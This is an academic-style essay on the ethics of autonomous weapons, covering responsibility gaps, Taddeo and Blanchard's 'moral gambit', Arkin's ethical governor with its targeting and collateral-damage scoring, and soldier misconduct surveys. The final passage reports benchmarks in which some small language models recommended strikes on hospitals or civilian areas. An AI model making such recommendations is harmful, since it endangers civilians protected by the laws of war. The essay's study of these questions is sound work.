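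If the drone had gone on learning after the tests, the figure of one in 400 would describe an earlier version, and the commander would no longer know what risk she was imposing. Himmelreich could call her reckless for launching it, and Simpson and Müller could say that no one had shown that it met the standard. For this reason, Miller would want the army to switch off learning during missions. The blame would then be for deciding to use an untested weapon, and Sparrow's gap would be smaller than it first appeared.

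The hard case is the original one, in which a well-tested drone fails while operating within its limits and no one has been careless. To establish whether an incident fits that case, an inquiry would need the test results, the exact software version and the commander's orders. It would also need the power to demand evidence from the manufacturer, even after the army had paid the families.

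## Taddeo's proposal that people accept blame in advance

When a well-tested weapon kills the wrong people and no one has been careless, an inquiry may find no one to blame. Taddeo proposes that a person voluntarily accept responsibility, before use, for whatever an unpredictable weapon may do. She and Alexander Blanchard developed this idea, which they call a *moral gambit*, in a 2022 article, and it is the subject of the seventh of the eight chapters in her book. They allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons but forbid it for weapons meant to kill people. Because they find no other fair way to assign the blame for lethal weapons, they conclude that no one may use them.

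### Three uses of AI in defence

Taddeo holds that the ethics of military software depends less on its design than on what an army uses it for. An army might use nearly the same truck-recognition program to count its own vehicles in a depot, to follow an enemy convoy for an intelligence report, or to steer a drone into a truck, and each use raises different moral problems.

Taddeo distinguishes three kinds of purpose for AI in defence. "Sustainment and support" covers work such as logistics and intelligence analysis. "Adversarial and non-kinetic" uses act against an opponent without physical force, for instance by attacking computer networks. "Adversarial and kinetic" uses involve physical force. *Charting new waters*, a set of slides by Taddeo, places tactical decision aids and AI for soldiers in combat in this last group, alongside lethal autonomous weapons.

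The closer a use of AI is to force, the greater the risk. Support software can be opaque, so that no one can explain its results or answer for them. Adversarial uses can also escalate a conflict and harm people's rights, and physical force raises further questions about human dignity and just war. Intelligence is hard to place in this ranking, because a program that identifies one man's phone is doing support work, but its results can be used to bomb his house.

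Taddeo thinks the official principles for military AI largely overlook the problem of force. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector*, a podcast about her book, she complains that the British, American and NATO principles could apply equally to a bank, a hospital or a school. In the book, she proposes applying ethical principles at every stage of a system's life, from purchase to retirement, because new risks appear after the designers have finished.

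### What the weapon might do

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and the Pentagon's, except that it also describes how the weapon works internally. At a minimum, the weapon can change its own internal state in pursuit of a goal without anyone intervening. It may also be able to change its "transition rules", which determine how it moves from one state to another.

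Taddeo and Blanchard regard the ability to adapt, by changing its own rules, as a key feature of an autonomous weapon, and much of their argument depends on it. An ordinary thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees changes only its state. A thermostat that notices when the family gets up, and starts heating earlier, has changed its rule. But they write only that an autonomous weapon "may" have this ability, so their definition also covers a gun that follows fixed rules, which is much easier to predict.

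Real weapons can at least meet their definition. In the podcast, Taddeo ridicules definitions that require a machine to understand its user's intentions. A government that adopts such a definition can safely promise never to build a weapon that meets it, while building anything that falls short.

Unpredictability has a technical and an operational form. The technical form comes from the software. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in an argument with Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, that learning machines might develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Changes too small for a person to notice can also make image-recognition software confidently misidentify an object. No one could test every such change. If a picture has only 10,000 pixels, and each can become slightly lighter, become slightly darker or stay the same, the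 number of possible pictures has more than 4,700 digits.

The software can surprise people even when it works correctly. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general who appears with Taddeo in the podcast, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo astonished experts with move 37 of one game, which was a good move. A weapon might likewise achieve its goal in a way that its users would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

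Operational unpredictability comes from the environment where people use the machine. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow an example from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and its software well understood, the people who send it in cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what the tunnels contain. In war, the enemy adds to the uncertainty by trying to deceive the machine.

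The example also shows that unpredictability is not always a moral problem. The drone's users cannot predict its route, but they know it will make a map and will not shoot anyone. If they arm it and tell it to attack fighters, it matters a great deal whether the man around the next bend is a fighter or a villager taking shelter. Predictability is therefore mostly about whether people can foresee what matters morally. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that predictability varies with the setting, and that a weapon's range and payload limit what it can do.

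Taddeo says in the podcast that people do not fully control what they cannot fully predict. Himmelreich would reply that a commander can still control the risk she imposes, even if she does not control each result.

### Why blame seems unfair

Suppose a navy posts an autonomous boat outside a harbour to stop raiders by tangling their propellers. One night it disables a ferry, which drifts onto rocks, and several passengers are badly hurt. The officer who posted the boat had followed her instructions, and no test had suggested that it would attack a ferry.

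Taddeo and Blanchard take from traditional ethics four conditions for blaming her fairly:

- *Intention*: she meant to bring about the effect.
- *Causation*: her decision caused it.
- *Consequence*: she understood what the effects would be, and their moral significance.
- *Choice*: she was free to act otherwise.

They set the choice condition aside because it raises the general problem of free will, which is not specific to machines. They think unpredictability undermines the other three conditions. The officer meant to stop raiders and could not foresee that she would stop a ferry. On causation, they point out that a person who intends one thing does not intend everything it causes. That is true, but it looks like a second problem with intention, since posting the boat plainly helped cause the accident.

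The intention condition is also stricter than ordinary morality, since people can be to blame for harm they never intended. Taddeo and Blanchard recognise negligence, but they are concerned with behaviour that no one could have anticipated. In those cases, whether someone is to blame depends mostly on the consequence condition.

Taddeo and Blanchard then reject three ways of finding someone else to blame. Collective responsibility, which Isaac Taylor defends, treats the people behind a weapon as a group with a shared intention. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that the group is too scattered to share an intention, so blaming all of it would be unfair to some members.

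Another approach spreads responsibility along the chain of command and gives senior officers the largest share because they have more authority and information. But a sailor who works with the boat every day may understand its faults better than an admiral, and details tend to get lost as reports move up the chain. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that better reporting could solve this. They think control is a deeper problem, because superiors are held responsible for their subordinates' misconduct on the assumption that they could have foreseen and prevented it.

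The philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "faultless" responsibility avoids the problem of intention. Everyone whose actions contributed to the harm is responsible for it, whether or not they were careless, so that they all have a reason to do better. This might well lead to a safer boat. But Floridi does not offer it as a way to distribute punishment, and Taddeo and Blanchard think victims are owed someone who deserves blame. Floridi's approach also requires working out who contributed what, which can be difficult if the software is opaque and impossible if the government is secretive.

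### The gambit and the institutions around it

Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that people have to accept responsibility for unforeseeable outcomes themselves, since no one can fairly impose it on them. Before deploying the boat, the officer would have to understand that it might do something no one predicted, do all she could to limit the danger, and agree to take the blame personally if it went wrong anyway. The designers and developers would also accept blame in advance for their own part.

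The gambit has to be voluntary. A superior cannot order someone to make it, and holding a rank does not commit anyone to it. Someone who had no say in whether to use the weapon cannot make it. Taddeo and Blanchard want the person who accepts responsibility to treat later blame as a judgement on her own character, and she could hardly do that if she had accepted responsibility only to keep her job.

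They make eight recommendations to help armed forces support people facing this choice:

1. Buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly. A separate program that explains an opaque system may explain it wrongly.
2. Assess which features make the weapon hard to predict, and improve them.
3. Give the people who decide on its use a thorough understanding of both the technology and the place of deployment.
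4. Keep a record of how the weapon was specified, developed and bought, and pass relevant information to those people promptly.
5. Justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits and showing that it is necessary.
6. Take measures to prevent deaths, such as a remote off switch.
7. Set up a process for identifying mistakes and making amends.
8. Have both the weapon and the procedures for buying and using it audited on ethical grounds.

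Most of these would be sensible even if nobody made a gambit. They would also shrink the responsibility gap by making more accidents foreseeable. If the officer has read a frank report on the boat's weaknesses, she will be to blame for more of its accidents, whether or not she volunteered to accept blame.

### Why the gambit excludes killing

Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, so a lethal autonomous weapon is one that people use to kill or permanently injure human beings. A non-lethal one may incapacitate people temporarily or destroy equipment. On this definition, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles is non-lethal. A drone that hunts tanks is harder to place, because its users want to destroy a vehicle and know there is a crew inside.

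They object to a lethal gambit because the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. They think the case of civilians is simple, because using a weapon that identifies human targets unpredictably violates the principle of distinction.

Enemy soldiers are a harder case, since many philosophers think soldiers have given up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but insist on two conditions. The first is that the killing must be necessary. They can imagine an emergency so grave that a country's survival depends on lethal autonomous weapons, but they think it very unlikely. The second condition comes from the moral equality of combatants. Drawing on Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, they describe soldiers on both sides as parties to an unwritten contract that forbids wanton or careless killing. Under this contract, a soldier accepts that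 an enemy may kill him on purpose, but not that he may die because an enemy took a risk on a machine and it went wrong.

The argument from equality is less convincing than the argument from carelessness. If both armies used the same drones, their soldiers would run the same risks and have the same rights, so they would still be equals. But soldiers in both armies could complain that the other side had taken too little care over whom it killed.

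The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also less secure than it looks, because non-lethal weapons can kill. The passengers on the ferry could have drowned, and they never agreed to the officer's gamble either. Taddeo and Blanchard recognize this danger, so they allow the gambit only if its users have reduced the risk of death to the lowest possible level, but they leave what level is acceptable to later research. If some risk of accidental death is acceptable for a boat that stops raiders, they need to explain why no risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable for a drone that attacks soldiers.

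### Stray shells

Artillery gives another reason to doubt this step, because if unpredictable killing were always forbidden, most artillery would be forbidden too. Gunners know that some shells will miss, and that a shell may kill a farmer or a soldier at whom no one was aiming. Proportionality does not forbid all such harm to civilians, and a soldier is not wronged merely because the gunners who killed him were aiming at the next trench.

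Taddeo and Blanchard can reply that gunners know roughly how far their shells stray. Suppose half of a howitzer's shells land within 150 metres of the target and almost all land within 500. An officer can draw a circle on a map and find out who lives inside it. A drone that searches a valley for people to attack might make its mistake anywhere in the valley. It may also repeat the same mistake, because its errors are not random like a howitzer's.

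This matters even if the two weapons have the same average error rate. Suppose 400 drones each make one attack, using software that goes wrong once in 400 attacks on average. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about one wrongful attack, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose instead that the software always fails in snow and never otherwise, and that snow falls on one day in 400. The average error rate is the same, but summer tests would not reveal the fault, and if the army launches the drones on a snowy day, all 400 attacks will be wrong.

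Shells and learning machines do differ, but in how well people know their patterns of errors. A drone that its makers had tested in snow, fog and smoke, and that could attack only inside a small area, might be easier to predict than an old howitzer. Wood takes this view of the law in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), where he asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. Taddeo and Blanchard prohibit lethal weapons only "insofar as" these are unpredictable, and they have given no reason to forbid one that is as predictable as a shell.

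In the podcast, Deverell imagines a weapon system with a 99% chance of correctly identifying and locating a target, a 99% chance of choosing a suitable weapon, and a 99% chance of hitting the target lawfully. He asks why an army should not use it if it does better than people. The three figures multiply to about 97%, so roughly three attacks in a hundred would go wrong at some stage, though not every failure would kill someone. Whether that is better than people depends on the people and the mission. Taddeo replies that adoption has moved faster than public debate and regulation. Elsewhere, she treats predictability as a matter of thresholds and wants societies to decide how much risk they will accept. That is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on lethal weapons, unless no foreseeable machine will reach the threshold for killing.

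### Whether a person can volunteer for blame

Accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who asks the police to blame her for her son's burglary is still not a burglar. If accepting blame were enough, an army could close every responsibility gap by hiring someone willing to accept it.

People can, however, volunteer for some kinds of responsibility. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend does not, even though she did nothing wrong. Similarly, the officer could promise to explain the ferry accident in public, apologise to the passengers and resign. The promise would give her new duties, but it would not show that she had acted badly, and Taddeo and Blanchard need to show that if blame is to be a judgement on her character.

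Their best reply is that the officer would be answering for her own decision to use a weapon she knew was unpredictable. But if that decision was unreasonable, she is to blame for recklessness anyway, and her consent adds little. If it was reasonable, it is hard to see how her consent turns it into a fault. The gambit is still useful in the second case, because the victims then have someone who will answer to them. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel something that a bystander would not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. An officer who has made the gambit has promised not to dismiss the harm she caused.

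Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, had already proposed something similar. They would ask a high-ranking military or political figure, such as a general or a president, to sign a "blank check" accepting the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do. They argue that this would let an army that used such weapons meet Sparrow's demand for a responsible person, though they do not endorse the weapons. If no one was willing to sign, the army should not use them. They suggest asking serving officers now whether they would sign, since widespread refusal might be enough to halt development.

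Taddeo and Blanchard compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who answers for her crew's misconduct even when she did nothing to cause it. They admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, because it links a person to an act she did not cause. They think informed consent makes it fair, and that the prestige of high office is reasonable compensation for accepting possible blame. The signatory would also get the praise if the machines behaved admirably.

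Taddeo and Blanchard object that this makes people responsible in name only, because they are blamed for the office they hold rather than for what they decided and did. They require the person to have taken part in designing, developing or deploying the weapon. This is an improvement, because a general who accepted blame three years ago and was asleep during the attack has a much weaker connection to the victims than the officer who stationed the boat. The comparison with the captain is also imperfect, since losing a command is not the same as deserving blame.

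Champagne and Tonkens deny that blame requires any causal connection to the act, but they give little reason to abandon such a common belief. They also write that the moral consequences of the gamble "would fall squarely on the gambler". Some also fall on the people the weapon kills, which is why Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal weapons.

### Armies that do not punish, and officers who will not act

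Even if the gambit works in theory, armed forces would have to enforce it, and the philosopher Bartek Chomanski doubts that they would. He argues that responsibility means little without consequences for the responsible person, and that armed forces have a poor record of imposing them.

His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, as US troops were leaving Afghanistan. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an Islamic State attack. In September it admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. A high-level investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended punishing no one, and in December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

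People had chosen the target in Kabul, and journalists around the world reported on the strike. Chomanski infers that an army is even less likely to punish anyone when a machine has chosen the target and the damage is less shocking. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that the American military justice system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders, who might have their own conduct to protect, decide whether a case went to trial.

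The Kabul case is not conclusive, because an army may decline to punish people either to protect them or because they did nothing that deserves punishment. When the army investigates itself, outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right. A public record of who had accepted responsibility would help a little, but an independent prosecutor would help more. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to AI itself.

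Chomanski concedes that the gambit could have some effect without punishment. An officer who has accepted responsibility may feel guilty, and journalists or victims can blame her even if her superiors do not. He objects to Taddeo and Blanchard's institutional recommendations because they depend on armed forces that have little incentive to follow them.

But if armed forces did punish people who lost their gambits, Chomanski expects that officers would become too cautious, because they would face blame for accidents but seldom for failing to act. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's leader, Henry Miller, recalled that his supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to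 sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

An officer might similarly refuse to use an autonomous weapon during an ethics audit, even if it would save lives. Chomanski finds some support in the record of United Nations peacekeepers. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys near Srebrenica, although peacekeepers were nearby. The UN later gave most missions a mandate to protect civilians by force, but the missions have rarely used it. The lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver think one reason is that peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than penalties for failing to act. Chomanski does not claim that this fear explains the massacre.

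The seriousness of the problem depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. If she leaves a surveillance boat in port, probably no one dies, but if she hesitates to switch on a gun that shoots down missiles, she may lose the ship. Taddeo and Blanchard count such guns as non-lethal, so their restriction to non-lethal weapons does not remove the danger of excessive caution. An army could reduce that danger by also holding officers to account for unreasonable refusals, though it is much harder to identify the people who would have lived if someone had acted. Chomanski does not want to abandon the gambit, but he wants its supporters to consider how it would affect both mistaken uses of weapons and mistaken refusals to use them.

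### Just war theory

Blame is only part of Taddeo's case against lethal autonomous weapons. In her final chapter, she uses just war theory to ask whether anyone may use these weapons at all. She requires them to satisfy necessity, proportionality and distinction, and she thinks that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines raises doubts about legitimacy, however sophisticated the machines are.

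Just war theory has separate principles for going to war and for fighting it. Taddeo and Blanchard think the principles for going to war are a poor basis for judging autonomous weapons. Many critics appeal to them, arguing that governments will go to war more readily if machines can do the fighting. A war is proportionate if the good it does justifies the harm, but nobody can reliably calculate this in advance, and Taddeo says in the podcast that nobody can really tell what difference autonomous weapons would make to the balance. A government may be more willing to start an unjust war if it has cheap and safe weapons, but it would still be wrong to start it, and the same weapons might help another country defend itself.

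This does not remove Simpson and Müller's worry that such weapons may make war too likely. That worry is a good reason for caution about buying them, but it does not show that each use of them is wrong.

Taddeo gives more weight to the principles for fighting, and complains in the podcast that people who write ethical guidelines for defence avoid discussing necessity. Necessity creates a particular difficulty for lethal machines. A soldier who meets an armed enemy at close range may have to shoot at once, because waiting could get her killed. A drone in the same position risks only itself if it waits or tries to disable the enemy's rifle. The more capable the drone is, the more often it could stop him without killing him. An army that wanted it to shoot would have to show that waiting endangered someone else, such as troops farther down the road.

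## Arkin's ethical governor and the case for machines that kill more lawfully

A drone's ability to wait instead of shooting can also be an argument for lethal machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin gives six reasons to expect robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The first is that a robot need not fire when it is unsure who is in front of it.

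Robots can also carry better sensors, combine reports from many sources faster than a person could, and act without fear or anger. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Scenario fulfilment may help explain why the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot fighting alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might make them behave better.

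Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use robots in them. He asks whether robots could break the law less often than people do, and he does not expect them to be perfect.

### How the governor works

Between 2007 and 2009 Arkin designed software to do this. He called its central component an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The rest of the robot's software looks for targets and proposes attacks. The governor sits between that software and the weapons and can change or block any proposal.

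The governor applies two sets of coded rules. *Prohibitions* come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire on a particular mission. One prohibition protects hospitals and another rules out attacks outside the mission area. *Obligations* come from the rules of engagement alone and require the robot to attack certain targets, such as enemy convoys. An army can change the mission's rules from one day to the next, but changing the coded laws of war requires two-key permission.

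Before the robot can fire, its proposal has to pass five tests:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with at least the degree of certainty that the mission requires. If it is less certain, it can try to get a better look.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
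5. Some combination of weapon and firing position would stop the target without causing more civilian harm than the target is worth.

The governor allows an attack only if the attack has been ordered and no prohibition applies. This makes it stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to attack many targets without being ordered to. When soldiers surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, the software reclassifies them as non-combatants and instructs friendly troops to take them prisoner. A working governor would have detected the surrender and stopped Sparrow's aircraft from bombing the column, however useful the bombing seemed.

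When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible. An inquiry could use that record to explain why the machine held fire, or to find the missing rule after a wrongful attack.

### One convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype and tested it in a simulator. In one demonstration, a drone with four missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds a small enemy convoy in an area where the drone is allowed to attack. There is a hospital close to the convoy on the west, a crowded block of flats to the north, and a stopped taxi to the south. The drone's control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy target it recognises.

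The governor first checks the prohibitions. The convoy is inside the permitted area and is not a protected site, so none applies. An obligation to attack enemy convoys does apply. The governor then selects a weapon. A missile has a 20% chance of stopping the convoy and a bomb 90%, so the governor starts with the bomb and tests different places to drop it.

At one release point the bomb would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. Other points would put the flats at risk. The convoy scores 2 on a five-point scale of military necessity, and at that score the governor accepts only "low" collateral damage. The governor eventually finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It approves the attack because no release point would remove the danger to civilians completely and the score allows a little harm.

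If someone had given the convoy a score of 1, the governor would have permitted no civilian harm and would have had to find another weapon or hold its fire. At 3 or 4 it would have permitted medium harm, and at 5 high harm. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration, but a real governor would also need values. The safety of the taxi's passengers therefore depends on whoever filled in the table and whoever scored the convoy, neither of whom knew about the taxi.

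Another demonstration shows how the law can change when someone turns it into code. Enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks an attack because they are close to a cultural landmark. The code extends the legal ban on attacking cultural property to anyone near it. This protects the mourners, but it would also protect a rocket launcher parked by the cemetery wall. A programmer chose this broader rule, and enemy commanders could learn to exploit it.

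In the two demonstrations, the governor starts with reliable information that the vehicles belong to the enemy, that one building is a hospital and that the car is a taxi. Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes accurate identification of targets. Arkin lists target identification among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with turning treaties into rules a machine can use. The prototype shows that a computer can apply coded rules to known facts, but in war establishing the facts is usually harder than applying the rules.

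### How soldiers behave

Arkin compares machines with people, so he needs evidence about both. His main source on people is a survey by the US Army surgeon general's office, which collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
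| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with little anger.

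*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for the soldiers alone that are in some respects worse than Arkin's. Thirteen per cent had needlessly damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, compared with the 55% implied by Arkin's figures.

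These numbers are disturbing, but they do not show how soldiers compare with autonomous weapons. Most of the misconduct that troops admitted to happened while they were living and working among civilians. A drone would not kick anyone during a house search, but only because it would not be searching houses. A useful comparison would require knowing how often soldiers and drones attack the wrong people in similar situations, which the survey did not measure. The survey is more relevant to Arkin's idea of robots as witnesses, since so many troops were unwilling to report one another.

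The survey also covers only certain troops at one time. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* announced that the Army had added more battlefield ethics to its training for junior leaders. But according to Warner and colleagues, there was still no systematic programme by mid-2007, when a second survey found similar levels of misconduct. A commander in Iraq then ordered one, in which officers led discussions lasting 60 to 90 minutes in total, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*.

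In one brigade, 13.6% of soldiers reported needlessly damaging property before the training, and 5.0% did about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Some soldiers may just have learned which answers were expected. The surveys also covered different months of the deployment, and Warner and colleagues found that heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a quieter period could explain part of the improvement. Still, if an afternoon of discussion can change soldiers' behaviour even slightly, a fair comparison would be between the best machines and well-trained soldiers.

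Some of Arkin's evidence could count against him. He cites a famous and disputed American study from the Second World War, in which only 15% of 400 men fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Arkin treats this as a weakness in soldiers, but reluctance to shoot also protects people soldiers should not shoot, and a machine would have none unless someone programmed it in.

### From fewer deaths to a duty

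Suppose evidence eventually showed that an army could attack a target either with soldiers, who would probably kill two civilians by mistake, or with a machine, which would probably kill one and put no soldiers at risk. Choosing the soldiers would mean accepting an extra civilian death, and perhaps some soldiers' deaths, so that a person chooses the target. A commander would need a very good reason for this. Without one, she would have a duty to use the machine, and governments would have some duty to develop it.

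The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends part of this argument. His *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Erich Riesen discusses in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA), holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk unnecessarily. Under this principle, if the cause is just and a remotely piloted drone can do the job about as well as a crewed aircraft, the army must use the drone. Strawser does not extend this duty to autonomous weapons because he thinks the in-principle objections to them are strong enough to override it. There is also less risk left to remove, because a drone pilot at a base in Nevada is already about as safe as a combatant can be.

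Riesen replies that such pilots still face depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. He extends Strawser's principle to cover psychological risk and *moral risk*, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. On this version, an autonomous weapon only has to match the average record of weapons with a human in the loop, because it would spare soldiers the burden of killing.

Riesen defends the idea of moral risk with an example. An army is considering a drone strike on a house with three terrorist leaders and three civilians inside. Either a commander can decide alone, or a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders can vote in secret. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to decide correctly. He thinks the badness of culpability, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. If it grew with the square of the amount, for instance, one person carrying eleven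 units would suffer a harm of 121, while eleven people carrying one unit each would suffer a total harm of 11. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread culpability among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

But culpability may not divide this way. If eleven people plan a murder together, each may be fully guilty, rather than one-eleventh guilty. Spreading responsibility can also make people careless. Riesen accepts that it might do this to drone pilots, but he thinks it could not affect an autonomous weapon, because the machine behaves the same way whoever is responsible. That is true of the machine once it is in the air, but the people who decide where to send it and how thoroughly to test it can still become careless.

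Riesen's argument about non-lethal force is stronger, because it concerns the people under attack. Since an army can risk losing a robot, it can require more certainty before the robot fires, or send it to destroy a man's rifle instead of killing him. Riesen takes the idea of destroying the rifle from John Canning, who hoped to build a machine that would target weapons instead of people. A civilian who had a gun for protection might then survive an attack and lose only the gun. But a remotely piloted robot could do the same, so this is mainly an argument for unmanned weapons, and Riesen has to combine it with his argument about soldiers' burdens to reach a conclusion about autonomous ones.

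Arkin opposes banning autonomous weapons now and supports continued research, but he accepts that other objections might outweigh his reasons. Like Strawser, he is writing about just wars, but a government fighting an unjust war will probably claim the same duty to protect its soldiers.

### Whether rules can capture the judgement

The political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects this way of reasoning in "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter in Bareis and Bächle's collection. She argues that these defences of autonomous weapons treat ethics as a technical problem. Riesen's principle has the form of a computer instruction. It requires a superior to choose the least risky way of achieving a good goal, provided that this does not violate justice or make the world worse. Schwarz points out that he leaves those conditions vague. Most of the moral difficulty is in them, so the precision of the rest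 of the principle does not help much.

The governor has the same weakness. It compares civilian harm precisely with military necessity, but someone first has to decide that the convoy's necessity is 2. Two careful officers might score it differently, and the software cannot determine which score is right.

Schwarz also objects that arguments about soldiers' trauma direct attention away from the people they kill. She discusses Cappuccio and colleagues (2022), who argue that armies should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons because only beings with a conscience can be traumatised by an order to kill. Their argument focuses on the person who has to kill and almost ignores the person who dies. Her objection is a fair criticism of Riesen's point about moral risk. It has less force against his argument for non-lethal weapons and hardly applies to Arkin, whose stated aim is to save non-combatants.

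Schwarz's deeper objection is that moral responsibility exists only among people, who can resent, forgive and answer to one another. A machine might make the same decisions as a good soldier without taking part in these relationships. If that makes its killing wrong, it would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. But her argument gives no way to weigh this wrong against the lives of civilians whom a better machine would have spared, and Arkin's case depends on sparing them.

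Strawser and others make a related claim, that ethics requires judgement and no list of rules can replace it. Riesen replies that an autonomous weapon is an extension of human judgement. People decide in advance what counts as surrender and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and whether a machine can apply those decisions reliably is an empirical question. This works best for situations that people foresaw. A soldier who meets an unforeseen one, such as fighters carrying a wounded child towards an ambulance, can ask what the rules are for.

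Software that learns from examples can respond to cases for which nobody wrote a rule, so the objection to lists of rules applies to it less directly. But an army that relied on such software would lose much of what made Arkin's design attractive, because the software may not be able to report the reason it blocked an attack in the way a governor can, by citing a specific rule.

### Whether the machines can be built

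Paddy Walker argues in *War Without Oversight* (2025) that weapons with no human supervision are neither practical nor feasible for armed forces. Hamilton and Wood summarise his reasons in *Book Review*. Such a weapon would need to understand the meaning of what it detects, and Walker doubts that programmers can code that understanding. No single set of rules could prepare it for the uncertainty of a battlefield, and enemies would develop countermeasures. An army that fielded it would have to accept poor results, legal violations and serious risks. Walker thinks an army could not use the weapon lawfully without supervision, even if engineers solved the technical problems.

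Hamilton and Wood praise the book's thoroughness but object that it concentrates on the most advanced and speculative weapons. Armies are mostly automating narrow functions while a person stays in or on the loop. Hamilton and Wood also complain that Walker uses several definitions of an autonomous weapon, so it is sometimes unclear which machines his arguments cover. His claim about feasibility should likewise specify which machines it covers. It is clearly possible to build a weapon that selects targets. Ships' guns work well against missiles, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly chose its own target. Walker's doubts are much more plausible when applied to a weapon that must select targets lawfully among civilians.

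Tests from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence, mostly about general-purpose models rather than the software inside weapons. Some of these tests concern recognition. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes scores for 13 models that can interpret images. On one set of images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best of them, scored about 58% when it had to choose from a fixed list of answers and about 65% when it also had to reason step by step. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to present abilities. The improvement is more interesting, because it means that a test result depends on the instructions as well as the model.

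A single score also hides which mistakes a system makes, and confusing an ambulance with an armoured car is more serious than confusing two kinds of tank. Engineers usually look for patterns in the errors by hand. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could group a classifier's errors and describe what each group has in common. On civilian images, the method found flaws that the researchers had added on purpose. A tool like this could eventually reveal that a weapon fails in snow, for example. On military images, the method grouped pictures by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped, so it does not yet separate the causes of error cleanly.

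Other tests examine the legal judgement of language models, the technology behind chatbots. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military law and doctrine, describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which a commander would need to know.

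Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such decisions with *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Specialists in military law wrote checklists for grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three larger open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

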